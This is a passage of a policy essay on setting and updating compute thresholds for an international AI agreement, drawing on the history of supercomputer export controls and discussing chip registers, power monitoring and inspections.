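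Meanwhile, ordinary computers were catching up with the limits. By 2004, most new desktop computers were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. In 1997, a company needed a licence to sell a 10,000 MTOPS computer to a Russian university, but seven years later that speed was normal for an office computer.

The switch to APP itself relaxed the limit. Every computer rated at 190,000 MTOPS or less was also under 0.75 WT, as were some above the old limit. The bureau expected licence applications for such computers to fall by about 90 per cent, or six applications in six months, so exporters were by then filing only about seven every six months.

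Officials sometimes set limits with future machines in mind. The Wassenaar states chose 0.04 WT as the limit for software and technology used to develop and produce computers because chipmakers expected to be producing a 0.0384 WT processor by the end of 2007. The limit was 4 per cent above a forecast for only two years ahead.

Officials also forgot to update some numbers that depended on the main limit. One US rule required them to notify Congress before licensing certain exports to states that supported terrorism, but exempted computers of 500 MTOPS or less. Once the national-security level reached 2,000 MTOPS in 1998, every computer controlled at that level was too powerful for the exemption. The bureau admits that it "repeatedly overlooked" the exemption, which it removed only in 2006. An agreement with several connected thresholds, like the MIRI draft's limits for runs and clusters,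 should specify which ones must change together.

### Joining permitted computers

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, found a more basic fault. Its report *Export Controls* (2000) called the system "ineffective" because it controlled individual machines and could not stop a country from linking many computers that needed no licence. The limit was then 28,000 MTOPS, so ten single-processor computers of 20,000 MTOPS each would have needed no licence. With fast enough connections, their combined rating would have been 20,000 + (9 × 15,000) = 155,000 MTOPS.

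In 1999 a House committee under Representative Christopher Cox reported that Chinese users were already joining less powerful American computers to get more speed. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, concluded in 2001 that no single figure, including MTOPS, adequately measured a system's performance.

APP didn't solve the problem, because its technical notes exclude processors connected by local area networks or through software. A company could buy racks of ordinary servers and link them without creating a controlled "computer". The bureau also considered Chinese clusters built from off-the-shelf parts when it chose 0.75 WT, so the limit in effect followed what China could already build for itself.

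Officials considered controlling the connections instead. The 2006 US list covered external links faster than 1.25 gigabytes per second, but critics of tighter limits argued that network equipment was cheap and available from other countries.

As with gaming cards, a declaration can handle clusters better than an export licence because it describes machines already in place, including how the owner has connected them. The GAO's criticism therefore strongly supports counting groups of chips, but gives less support for abandoning computing power as a measure.

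### Ordinary buyers and weapons laboratories

The lower limits for military buyers caused another problem, because a seller had to know who the buyer really was. GAO (1998) describes the illegal export of 17 computers without a licence to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. McLoughlin and Fergusson put the number at 16 and report that the United States asked for them back. After two years of negotiations, Russia moved the computers to a new commercial computing centre in the same city.

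An agreement that exempted civilian clusters, or set a higher threshold for them, would have the same problem, because the owner could switch the chips to other work after the government had classified the cluster as civilian.

### Justifying each new number

The defence authorisation act for 1998 required the president, before raising the limit, to report to Congress on whether foreign buyers could get similar computers elsewhere, what military uses the new limit would allow, and how those uses would affect national security.

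The auditors repeatedly found these reports inadequate. They complained that officials relied on how widely available the computers were and never established which military applications needed protecting at each level of performance. US law didn't define "widely available" or "controllable". GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) made a similar criticism of the rise to 190,000 MTOPS. That figure was the rating of a popular type of server with 32 Intel Itanium processors, so the new limit let American companies sell it without a licence. Four years later, GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the case for 0.75 WT still didn't fully meet the act's requirements.

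The criticism is fair, but it was hard to act on. McLoughlin and Fergusson mention that engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. A limit set at that level would have covered nearly every desktop computer on sale in 2004. Once ordinary office computers have the performance that matters for weapons, a limit low enough to control that performance covers far too many machines, and raising it to keep up with the market leaves that performance uncontrolled.

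### Notice periods and the market

The same act required exporters to give notice of any sale above 2,000 MTOPS to the China and Russia group. A higher threshold could take effect only six months after the president had justified it to Congress.

In July 1999 the Clinton administration proposed raising the notice level to 6,500 MTOPS. The six-month waiting period ended on 1 February 2000, and that day the administration announced that the level would have to rise again, to 12,500. This second increase took effect on 14 August, and on 30 August the administration announced more changes. Congress shortened the waiting period that October, and by 2006 it was 60 days.

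The delays also wasted inspectors' time. The act required US officials to check on exported computers after delivery, and by January 2002 they had a backlog of about 700 inspections. Some were for machines no longer advanced enough to be controlled. A compute inspectorate could have the same problem if an outdated threshold required it to keep visiting sites that no longer mattered.

By January 2001 President Clinton supported ending the computer controls because he saw no meaningful standard to base them on, but the law didn't allow him to end them. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the law's requirements. Some defenders of MTOPS accepted that it was flawed but thought it was better than no measure.

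### When states can't agree on an update

Reaching agreement was hard even between two parties. The United States and Japan, then the two main makers of supercomputers, had coordinated their sales to other countries since 1984. When the United States raised its limit to 2,000 MTOPS in 1993, Japan protested and raised its own only to 1,500.

Wassenaar states also take time to put agreed changes into national law. The United States adopted the December 2005 formula in under five months. But the president didn't send Congress the required report on the December 2009 increase until February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. The Bureau of Industry and Security put the last of the December 2021 decisions into effect in early 2023. During such gaps, exporters in one member state may need a licence for a computer that competitors in another can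 export without one.

Russia has been the bigger obstacle since 2022. *EU updates dual-use control list*, a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells, says that Russia has vetoed updates since it invaded Ukraine. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Finland and Sweden responded with their own national lists. Under EU law, once the European Commission has published one country's list, other member states can require licences for the same items, as Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains.

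In November 2025 the EU added items to its common list that the international groups had not agreed on. These items are numbered in a new "500" series, where quantum computers are 4A506. The next update extended the list to AI hardware. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that it added some advanced computing chips and assemblies, along with chipmaking equipment. The update took effect on 20 November 2026, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026). A government notice reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026) announced that Britain planned similar changes for 1 December.

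Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, including Russia, can apparently still reach consensus on technical corrections while disagreeing about the technologies that matter most to them. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists changes to the entries for lasers, cameras, parachutes and ceramic materials. Members also removed controls on some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. The statement doesn't mention computers.

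States that want stricter export controls can get around a veto because each of them controls its own exports. If the Netherlands adds a machine to its national list, Dutch companies need a licence to export it whether Russia agrees or not. Parties to a compute agreement couldn't get around a veto on declarations in the same way. If 20 of them wanted to halve the cluster threshold and one refused, the 20 could declare their own smaller clusters, but they couldn't oblige the other state to declare its own, which might be the ones they were worried about.

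### Why the limits only went up

These limits governed sales and did not require governments to tell each other how many fast computers they already owned. Officials raised them mainly to release goods that had become common, since a licence requirement achieves little if the buyer can get the same machine elsewhere. That reason does not apply to a declaration system, because a cluster is just as relevant to other states even if its owner could have bought the chips from someone else. This history therefore does not show that every computing threshold has to rise every year or two.

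Raising a declaration threshold also removes computers from the register, a drawback that raising an export limit doesn't have. When the United States raised its export limit from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, exporters stopped applying for licences for the machines in between. If those figures had been declaration thresholds, every computer in that range would have dropped off the register, although none had become less capable.

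A veto can also have a different effect in a compute agreement than on an export list. If a state blocks an increase on an export list, the limit stays too low and companies fill in forms for ordinary computers. In a compute agreement, the parties might need to lower the limit as training methods improve. A state that blocked the change would preserve an exemption, which it could use to enlarge its undeclared capacity without breaking any rule.

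## How AI compute thresholds age and who may change them

Export limits on computers rose because hardware kept improving. A compute agreement would also have to deal with progress in training methods, which gives states a reason to lower its thresholds.

As hardware improves, more owners can afford a cluster above a fixed threshold, and the same cluster fits into a smaller building, which other states are less likely to notice. The cluster's capacity stays the same, because the threshold counts operations, and 16 H100-equivalents will perform as many in 2030 as they do today. The reason to raise the threshold as hardware improves is that there might otherwise be more registered clusters than inspectors can check. The reason to lower it is that better training methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability, so a run below a fixed threshold can produce a model that once took a much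 larger run.

### Cheaper hardware

Epoch AI estimates that the processing performance an average dollar bought rose 49 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's older *Trends in GPU price-performance* found doubling times of two to three years. Progress also comes in bursts, with price-performance growing only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubling in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

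If prices keep falling at Epoch AI's central rate, the capacity of 16 H100s will cost about $150,000 in 2028, down from $500,000 in 2025, and many more university departments could afford it. Owners are also buying more capacity in total. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports 2.6-fold annual growth in the world's compute capacity. If every owner's holdings grew at that rate, an owner with 400 H100-equivalents would cross a threshold of 1,000 within 12 months.

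Koopmanschap and Barten warn that hardware progress also makes a threshold harder to enforce. If new chips needed a third of the power, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 3.3 MW instead of 10 MW, and satellites might not detect it.

The parties do not have to raise a declaration threshold if the register grows too long. Inspectors can instead visit a smaller share of the registered sites, and the sites they do not visit still count in the national totals.

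### Better training methods

If training methods become *g* times more efficient each year, the computation needed for a fixed capability after *t* years is

C(t) = C(0) ÷ g^t.

If efficiency triples every year, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 27 in three years. A training run of 10^24 FLOP can then match one that used 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4.

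Threefold a year is near the low end of recent estimates of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists two statistical studies with a central estimate of three, one from 2024 with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 64 and one from 2025 with an interval of 2 to 40. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess of about four by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates between four and eight, using Meta's Llama models as its reference. The highest estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which implies that the computation needed for a given capability halves every two months. The Epoch article offers its own guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2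 to 50.

The estimates vary widely, partly because developers rarely publish how much computation they used. One method is to pick a capability and track the smallest training run that achieves it, but this can give absurd results when there are few models to compare. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the computation, which implies a 244-million-fold gain in efficiency per year. Other studies fit a statistical model to many systems, but they may assume that every developer has equally good methods. The Epoch author, who made that assumption in an earlier paper, concedes that it may have greatly distorted the result.

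MIRI's figure is for catching up, meaning the least computation anyone has needed to match an existing capability. This is the right quantity for a treaty, because a violator with a small cluster would copy whatever methods were available. Drafters should therefore take the high estimates more seriously than forecasters of the most advanced models would.

The table shows what different rates would do to the MIRI draft agreement's thresholds in three years:

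| Annual gain | What 10^24 FLOP then matches | Run threshold to replace 10^24 | Cluster threshold to replace 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 2 |
| 3-fold | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 0.6 |
| 10-fold | 10^27 | 10^21 | 0.016 |
| 50-fold | 1.3 × 10^29 | 8 × 10^18 | 0.0001 |

A cluster threshold can't usefully fall below one chip, and at threefold annual gains the threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft would fall that far in about two and a half years. That is a strong reason for the draft to restrict research on training methods as well as computation. A threshold of 100,000 H100s starts higher, but it would still fall to the satellite limit of 10,000 in about two years at threefold annual gains, or in one year at tenfold gains.

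### Whether small runs gain as much as large ones

The formula assumes that a new method improves the efficiency of every run by the same factor. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) disputes this. It attributes most past gains to two changes that help large runs more than small ones. Developers replaced an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer, and later found a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. In the paper's experiments, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that doubles efficiency at 10^15 FLOP and multiplies it by 1,000 at 10^25.

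If this is right, the MIRI draft's reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP will age more slowly than California's 10^26. An agreement that stopped runs from growing would also slow the measured progress, because developers could no longer gain from making runs larger. Similarly, in the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, halving the growth of computing also halves the growth rate of the length of task that AI systems can complete.

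But the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extends their results to runs 100,000 times larger. The Epoch author thinks that better data also explains much of the progress, since models improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation. Better data can help small runs a great deal. DistilBERT, an early model trained on a larger model's output, kept 97 per cent of that model's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* considers whether gains depend on scale but doesn't have enough data to test this in detail. The parties would be unwise to assume that low thresholds will age slowly.

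An agreement should also allow for a sudden jump in training efficiency. The Epoch author gives roughly a 15 per cent chance that automated AI research would make training 100,000 times more efficient within a year. A run of 10^19 FLOP, or about three hours on one H100, would then achieve what previously took 10^24 FLOP. No threshold on training runs could keep up with that change, so the parties would have to fall back on controlling the chips.

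### How many models will cross the line

Hardware progress and rising investment also increase the number of runs that a fixed threshold covers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected the world's total AI compute and divided it among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. It forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26 FLOP. A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. For 2030, its cautious scenario gives 61 models and its aggressive scenario gives 528.

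In mid-2025, Epoch's public list had 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and 22 more that might be. Only two, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. These counts agree with the starting point Kumar and Manning used, but it is too early to test their forecast. Bertuzzi's April 2026 report of tens of models nearing 10^25 fits rapid growth at that level. The forecasts for 10^26 are less certain. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that leading companies were spending heavily on experiments and efficiency before committing to larger runs.

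The record is longer for a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, only two models exceeded it in 2017. Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* later confirmed 81, and by May 2025 Epoch counted at least 324. Fewer than half of those were prominent enough to be included in the dataset Epoch uses for its forecasts.

An inspectorate should expect more reports than any of these figures imply, because Epoch counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model and outsiders cannot count the runs a company never announces.

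### Six ways to change a threshold

Drafters can leave a number fixed until the parties amend it, or provide for changes in advance:

| Method | Speed | Predictability | Can one state block a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | Months or years | High | Yes, if amendments need consensus |
| Timetable | Automatic | High | No, once the treaty is in force |
| Efficiency index | As fast as the measurements | Moderate | Not formally, but it can withhold data |
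| Fraction of the largest run | Automatic | Low | No, but one huge run moves the line |
| Expiry date | Set in advance | Low near the date | Yes, if renewal needs consensus |
| Technical body | Days | Low | Depends on who can overrule it |

A threshold set as a fixed number is easy to comply with but slow to update. If an update took 27 months, as the Novichok amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention did after the Salisbury attack, a threshold for training runs would be out of date by a factor of about 180, assuming tenfold gains each year. A single state can also block an update, as Russia has done with the Wassenaar Arrangement's export control lists.

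With a **timetable**, the parties agree once on how fast the threshold changes. Suppose they cut the reporting threshold to a third each year. If methods improve tenfold a year, the threshold is 37 times too high after three years, and many important runs go undeclared. If methods improve only twofold a year, it is 3.4 times too low, and states file some needless reports. The second error does much less harm, so a timetable for declarations should favour fast cuts. It also needs a minimum threshold, because five such cuts would reduce 10^22 FLOP to 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which is about $23 of rented computing.

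An **index** would replace the forecast with a measurement. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes proposals to count "effective compute", so that a law could refer to 10^25 FLOP at 2023 efficiency much as a contract refers to 2023 dollars. But nobody has agreed on how to calculate it. If one index committee accepted that efficiency grows 3-fold a year and another accepted 60-fold, the first would set a threshold 20 times higher than the second after one year. A state could also keep an efficient new method secret, which would leave it out of the index. The runs monitored under the MIRI draft would provide some of the data for the index.

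California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 in effect tied its compute threshold to hardware prices. It would have covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more operations, so the smallest training run covered by the bill would have grown. That protects small companies, but a treaty needs the smallest covered run to shrink when training methods are improving.

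A threshold set as a **fraction of the largest run** keeps the workload steady. Kumar and Manning forecast that a threshold at one-tenth of the largest run to date would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. But the largest runs have been growing four- to fivefold a year, and at that rate the threshold would rise about 90-fold in three years while methods also improved. One state could also free everyone else's runs from declaration by carrying out one run ten times larger than any before. If the agreement capped the size of runs, the threshold would behave much like a fixed number. This method is better suited to a regulator who wants to watch the leading companies than to a treaty meant to reveal dangerous runs.

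An expiry date forces the parties to revisit the threshold, but its effect depends on what happens if they fail to agree on a new one. If the threshold lapses, a state that wants to declare nothing only has to wait, whereas an automatic drop to a tenth of the old value gives that state a reason to negotiate. A treaty can also require periodic reviews without setting an expiry date. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a survey which found that US agencies were more likely to review their rules when the law set a clear interval.

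### Giving a technical body the power

The European Commission can raise or lower the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by delegated act, a measure that fills in or amends details of an EU law without reopening the whole law. The European Parliament can object, and so can the Council, which represents the member governments. The Council needs a qualified majority to object, so no single government has a veto. The Commission can also designate an individual model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it. A treaty body with a similar power could require a state to declare one worrying training run without changing the threshold for everyone.

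Having the power doesn't guarantee its use, and as of April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a change.

The MIRI draft lets the Director-General of its inspectorate immediately change the run thresholds, the size of a covered cluster or the limits on research if delay would pose a security risk. The change expires after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and the United States and China each have a veto on the council. Another clause gives each council member a veto over all the inspectorate's decisions, but it is unclear whether a member could use it before the 30 days are up.

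The emergency power would work reasonably well for training runs, because states must report those before they start. It would do much less for clusters, because states update their registers only every 90 days and a lower cluster threshold could lapse before the next update was due. Each emergency change to the cluster threshold should have its own reporting deadline of perhaps ten days.

The veto also favours any state that gains from the old threshold. Suppose a Chinese laboratory finds a method that makes small runs ten times more effective, and the Director-General cuts the reporting threshold to a tenth. On day 31, China can restore the old threshold by refusing to approve the new one. The United States could do the same for an American laboratory. The draft could reverse the default, so that a lower declaration threshold stays in force unless every council member votes to end it.

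Neither government would give an official unlimited power of that kind. They might accept a limited version, such as letting the Director-General lower declaration thresholds to no less than a tenth of the treaty's numbers. Raising a declaration threshold or changing a prohibition threshold could still require consensus, since a mistaken ban does far more harm than a needless report.

### Chips and models that states already have

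Lowering a cluster threshold immediately brings some previously exempt owners under the rules. If the MIRI draft's threshold fell from 16 H100-equivalents to eight, a university department with 12 H100s would have a covered cluster and might have to move it into a monitored facility. The draft gives owners 120 days to do this, counted from the day the agreement takes effect, so the department would have no grace period if the cut came in the third year. A better rule would allow 30 days to declare the chips and 120 days to move them, based on what each owner held when the inspectorate first proposed the change.

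When a threshold rises, clusters that states have already declared should stay on the register, much as chemical plants remain subject to inspection for a time after their output falls. The parties could keep each cluster listed until its owner has destroyed the chips. This would take little extra work because the state has already supplied the details.

Advance notice of a lower prohibition threshold gives chip owners time to comply, but it also lets them rush to finish runs that will soon be banned. With 30 days' notice, the owner of 10,000 H100s could complete about 25 runs of 10^24 FLOP. Declaration requirements avoid this problem because they can apply retroactively, so that states report runs completed before the change. Developers would then have to keep records of runs below the current threshold, perhaps for three years and down to a hundredth of that threshold.

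Some runs will be under way when a threshold changes. The MIRI draft requires a state that discovers a run above the thresholds to report it and halt it until the inspectorate lets it resume. If that clause applied to runs that were legal when they began, an emergency cut to the thresholds could halt runs worldwide on the same day. For a declaration threshold, it would be enough for the state to report the run within a few days and let it continue.

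Finished models are harder to bring under a lower threshold, because nobody can verify that a state has deleted every copy. Suppose the parties lower the prohibition threshold from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP. A company that had already trained a model with 8 × 10^23 FLOP could keep it and, under the draft's separate limit for post-training, add another 10^23. The result would have nine times the computation allowed for a new model. Companies that expected a cut would have a reason to train as close to the old limit as they could before it took effect. The parties could weaken that incentive by lowering the post-training limit at the same time. They should also require each state to declare every model it holds above the new threshold, with its training computation, its date and any parent model, so that inspectors know which models could be trained further.

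## What a declaration obliges a state to explain

Moving a threshold also changes what other states can ask about, because an observation is an anomaly only if it conflicts with something a state declared or should have declared. Suppose an intelligence service sees trucks deliver 4,000 H100s to an undeclared warehouse. If the cluster threshold is 16 chips, the host government has to account for the delivery. If the threshold is 10,000, the government can reply that the site is below it and owes no further explanation, even if other states suspect that more trucks came on other days.

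The MIRI draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lets any party question another about "ambiguous situations", whether or not a declaration should have covered them. The other party has 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to clarify, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the draft doesn't specify what a clarification must contain, so a government asked about a building could reply in one sentence that it holds 12 chips.

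A state that doesn't believe the reply can request a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site within 24 hours. The Executive Council has to approve the visit by consensus, so the United States and China can each block any inspection, including one of their own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes to stop it.

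States also need to know what the others declared. The MIRI draft requires its inspectorate to give everything it receives to the United States and China, but does not guarantee other parties the same access. If Brazilian analysts noticed an unfamiliar data centre in another member state, they might not be able to tell whether it had been declared. A simple remedy would be to let any party submit a location and learn whether a declaration covers it.

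### Unlisted sites

An unlisted building is an anomaly only if the declaration has to cover sites as well as training runs. The threshold also has to relate to something outsiders can observe. If the threshold is a number of AI chips, the owner of a 50 MW building can say it is used to mine cryptocurrency, and outsiders can't disprove this from satellite images.

A state that says a high-power site holds no AI chips will often be telling the truth. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and large hospitals also draw a lot of power around the clock. A declaration could therefore include a short entry giving the owner and purpose of any site above, say, 10 MW that holds no AI chips. Leaving out a 50 MW building would then make the declaration incomplete,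 whatever the building contained.

### Chips bought but not registered

Sales records can reveal a gap in a state's declaration even if no one has found the building where the missing chips are kept. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of records from chipmakers, distributors and server manufacturers. They expect that even classified government projects bought their chips through a traceable seller at some point.

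Suppose 50,000 of the chips sold in a country are missing from its register. If the register only has to cover groups of chips above a threshold size, the government can say the missing chips are in groups too small to declare. With a threshold of 10,000 chips, five sites could hold them all. With a threshold of 16, they would have to be in at least 3,125 separate groups, which is much harder to believe. A lower threshold therefore makes the same gap stronger evidence of an omission, even before any inspection.

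Koopmanschap and Barten describe the corresponding balance for the world, using Epoch AI's data:

| | AI chips |
|---|---|
| Total | 20.2 million |
| Traced to an owning company | 15.7 million |
| Attributed to China, no company identified | 1.12 million |
| Other owners, some known and some unknown | 3.36 million |

They think further work could trace many of the chips in the last two groups, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is loose, since a million H100s at 40 per cent of their rated speed would perform 10^24 FLOP in 42 minutes. It also holds only if the known owners are hiding no chips. Epoch's catalogue of sites accounts for only about 3 million of the world's chips, so nearly 13 million have a known owner but no identified location. A company known to own 500,000 chips could keep 50,000 of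 them at an undeclared site without changing the number unaccounted for.

The balance also doesn't show which state has to explain a shortfall. If the parties' registers together fell two million chips short of world sales, each government could say its own register was complete. Smuggling makes this worse, because sales records would place smuggled chips in the original buyers' countries, whose governments would face questions about chips that were no longer there. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

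The agreement should assign every chip to the state of its last recorded buyer until that state shows that someone exported or destroyed it. Some governments would have to answer for smuggling they had failed to stop, but each missing chip would have one government responsible for finding out what happened to it.

### Electrical load

Inspectors can only roughly check a registered site's list of chips against its electricity use. According to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, an H100 and its share of the server use about 1 kW, and cooling at a small site adds another 30 to 110 per cent. A site with 100 H100s could therefore draw between 130 and 210 kW. A site drawing 200 kW might have 100 chips and inefficient cooling, or 150 chips and efficient cooling.

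The MIRI draft's register lists chips and their connections but not cooling equipment, so an owner could attribute unexpectedly high power use to air conditioning. Requiring each entry to state the expected power load, the type of cooling and any other large equipment would remove that excuse. The draft already discourages owners from keeping unrelated computers in the same facility, which leaves fewer other explanations for high power use.

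Finding unregistered chips from electricity data is harder. Sixteen H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kW, as much as 20 average American homes. A home using that much power would stand out, but a business might not. About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States draw more than 25 kW on average.

Daily patterns of power use reduce the number of buildings to examine, because most businesses use far less power at night, while AI chips can run around the clock. Of 796 measured buildings that averaged at least 50 kW, only six had a nearly flat load in a typical month. If the same share applied to all 943,000 buildings, about 7,100 would need a closer look. That figure is uncertain because the sample consists mostly of university and public buildings, and because 32 of the 796 had a flat load in at least one month.

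Electricity companies already do similar searches. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than about 3.8 kW, to help them find cannabis growers. But most such searches look for stolen power or for businesses paying household rates. A company that runs AI chips on an ordinary commercial account and pays its bills gives the utility no reason to investigate, so the agreement would have to require governments to run the search.

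Faster measurements can also detect the rhythm of a training run, but they still raise too many false alarms for national use. If each of the roughly 200,000 US distribution lines produced one false alarm a day, inspectors would receive six million a month.

Electricity screening also depends on accurate data. It can help a government find private violators on its own territory, but a government that is itself the suspect could falsify the data because it controls the meters.

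### How many inspections

A building's total load reveals little if AI chips account for only a small part of it. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* therefore also estimates how many random inspections would be needed among the roughly 235,000 US sites where 16 chips would be less than a fifth of the load. To have a chance *g* of finding at least one of *S* hidden groups, inspectors must visit this share of the sites:

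1 − (1 − *g*)^(1/*S*).

With 131 groups and a 95 per cent chance, the share is 2.3 per cent, or about 5,300 visits over two years. The table gives the annual number of visits for training runs that take two years on groups of 16 chips:

| Size of run (FLOP) | Groups needed | Visits a year if each finds the chips present | Visits a year if half do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 1,313 | 267 | 534 |
| 10^26 | 131 | 2,649 | 5,297 |
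| 10^25 | 13 | 24,112 | 48,224 |

For comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. The figures also depend on inspectors knowing how large the groups are. If inspectors don't know this, a run of 10^26 FLOP requires 6,748 visits a year even if every visit succeeds.

Smaller runs are harder to find because they need fewer groups. The table stops at 10^25 FLOP, ten times the MIRI draft's limit. If a run of 10^24 FLOP needed two groups, inspectors would, by the same formula, have to visit 78 per cent of the 235,000 sites in two years, or about 91,000 a year. Random inspections alone therefore couldn't enforce that limit in a country as large as the United States.

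An inspector who found 16 H100s in a basement would also face a legal problem, because the draft allows them. The discovery would matter only if the owner had to explain what the chips were doing and which other computers they exchanged data with. An agreement that relies on such inspections needs to require that explanation.

### A model that matches no declared run

Sometimes the evidence is a finished model. Suppose a company releases a model with 100 billion parameters and says that it trained on 15 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 9 × 10^24 FLOP, but its government has declared no run above 10^24. The government could give several innocent explanations:

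- **The model is older than the agreement.** Inspectors can check this only if states had to declare their existing models at the start.
- **The company trained it abroad.** This settles the matter if the agreement makes one particular state responsible for declaring the run, and if that state did so.
- **The company trained it in several stages, each below the threshold.** This is a full answer unless the agreement adds the stages together.
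- **The estimate is wrong.** If each token passes through only 10 billion of the parameters, the true figure is 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the threshold.

Outside estimates of training compute can easily be off by a factor of several, so they shouldn't count as proof of a violation. But any credible estimate above the run threshold could still oblige a state to give inspectors the number of active parameters, the number of tokens and the dates of training. This wouldn't help with models that a company keeps secret.

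### How a lower threshold multiplies innocent anomalies

Suppose inspectors use electricity data to enforce a cluster threshold of 625 H100s in the United States. At about 1.6 kW per chip, including cooling, such a cluster draws 1 MW. In the 2018 survey behind the building counts above, about 8,000 commercial buildings drew more than 1 MW on average. If 0.75 per cent of them have a flat load, as in the measured sample, inspectors would have to rule out about 60 buildings that contain no such cluster.

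The parties then lower the threshold by a factor of 39, to 16 chips, or roughly 25 kW. The number of buildings above the corresponding load rises 118-fold, to 943,000, because small buildings far outnumber large ones. Inspectors must now rule out 7,100 innocent buildings. If there are ten real violations at each threshold, the chance that a given anomaly is one of them falls from one in seven to about one in 700.

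Challenge inspections couldn't clear that backlog. The MIRI draft allows at most 20 a year in each country, so visiting all 7,100 buildings would take 355 years. The host government would have to do most of the work, and other states would check a sample of its results.

A lower threshold might also bring more real violations within scope, so the chance that any given building contains a violation need not fall so far. But a state that receives thousands of mistaken questions will start to treat them as a formality and will give a real anomaly the same routine reply.

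### Giving notice of harmless activity

Nuclear test bans have faced the same kind of false alarm. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did not cover underground tests because, as Scher and colleagues note, they were hard to detect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 covers them, but seismometers also pick up large explosions in mines and quarries. The treaty therefore asks states to give voluntary notice, in advance if possible, of any single chemical explosion equivalent to 300 tonnes of TNT or more. The notice gives the explosion's location, time and purpose, and the amount and type of explosive.

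These explosions are legal, and states are not required to report them. From a notice, analysts can learn what caused a tremor before anyone accuses the state of a nuclear test. The drafters chose to cover harmless events that analysts might misread in sensor data, whereas most declaration thresholds are meant to cover dangerous ones.

In a compute agreement, the equivalent would be notice of large cryptocurrency mines, supercomputers that do no AI work and other sites that draw a lot of power steadily. Governments would have a reason to cooperate because a site they had explained would attract fewer questions. But an explosion is over in seconds, while the owner of a cryptocurrency mine could replace its machines with AI chips and keep the same building and power supply. States would therefore need to renew these notices every year, and inspectors would have to visit a few of the sites.

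### Closing the gap below the threshold

Parties have three main ways to keep a state from ending every enquiry by saying that an item was below the threshold. They can require the state to show that the item is out of scope, require light notification of smaller sites, and carry out random checks.

A state could be required to show that an item is out of scope when another state presents specific evidence. It might not need a visit to do so. If a building's meter averaged 10 kW all year, the building can't have run more than 16 H100-equivalents continuously, since that many would draw about 15 kW even with efficient current chips. The reading wouldn't rule out stored chips or a short burst of work. But it reveals very little about the building, and Scher and colleagues consider electricity data easier to share than most intelligence.

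One drawback is that the accuser has to reveal what it knows. A government may not want to show that it has a source inside a rival's data centre, so some well-founded suspicions would never reach the inspectorate. States could also ask questions just to learn about each other's buildings. A yearly limit on requests would reduce that abuse.

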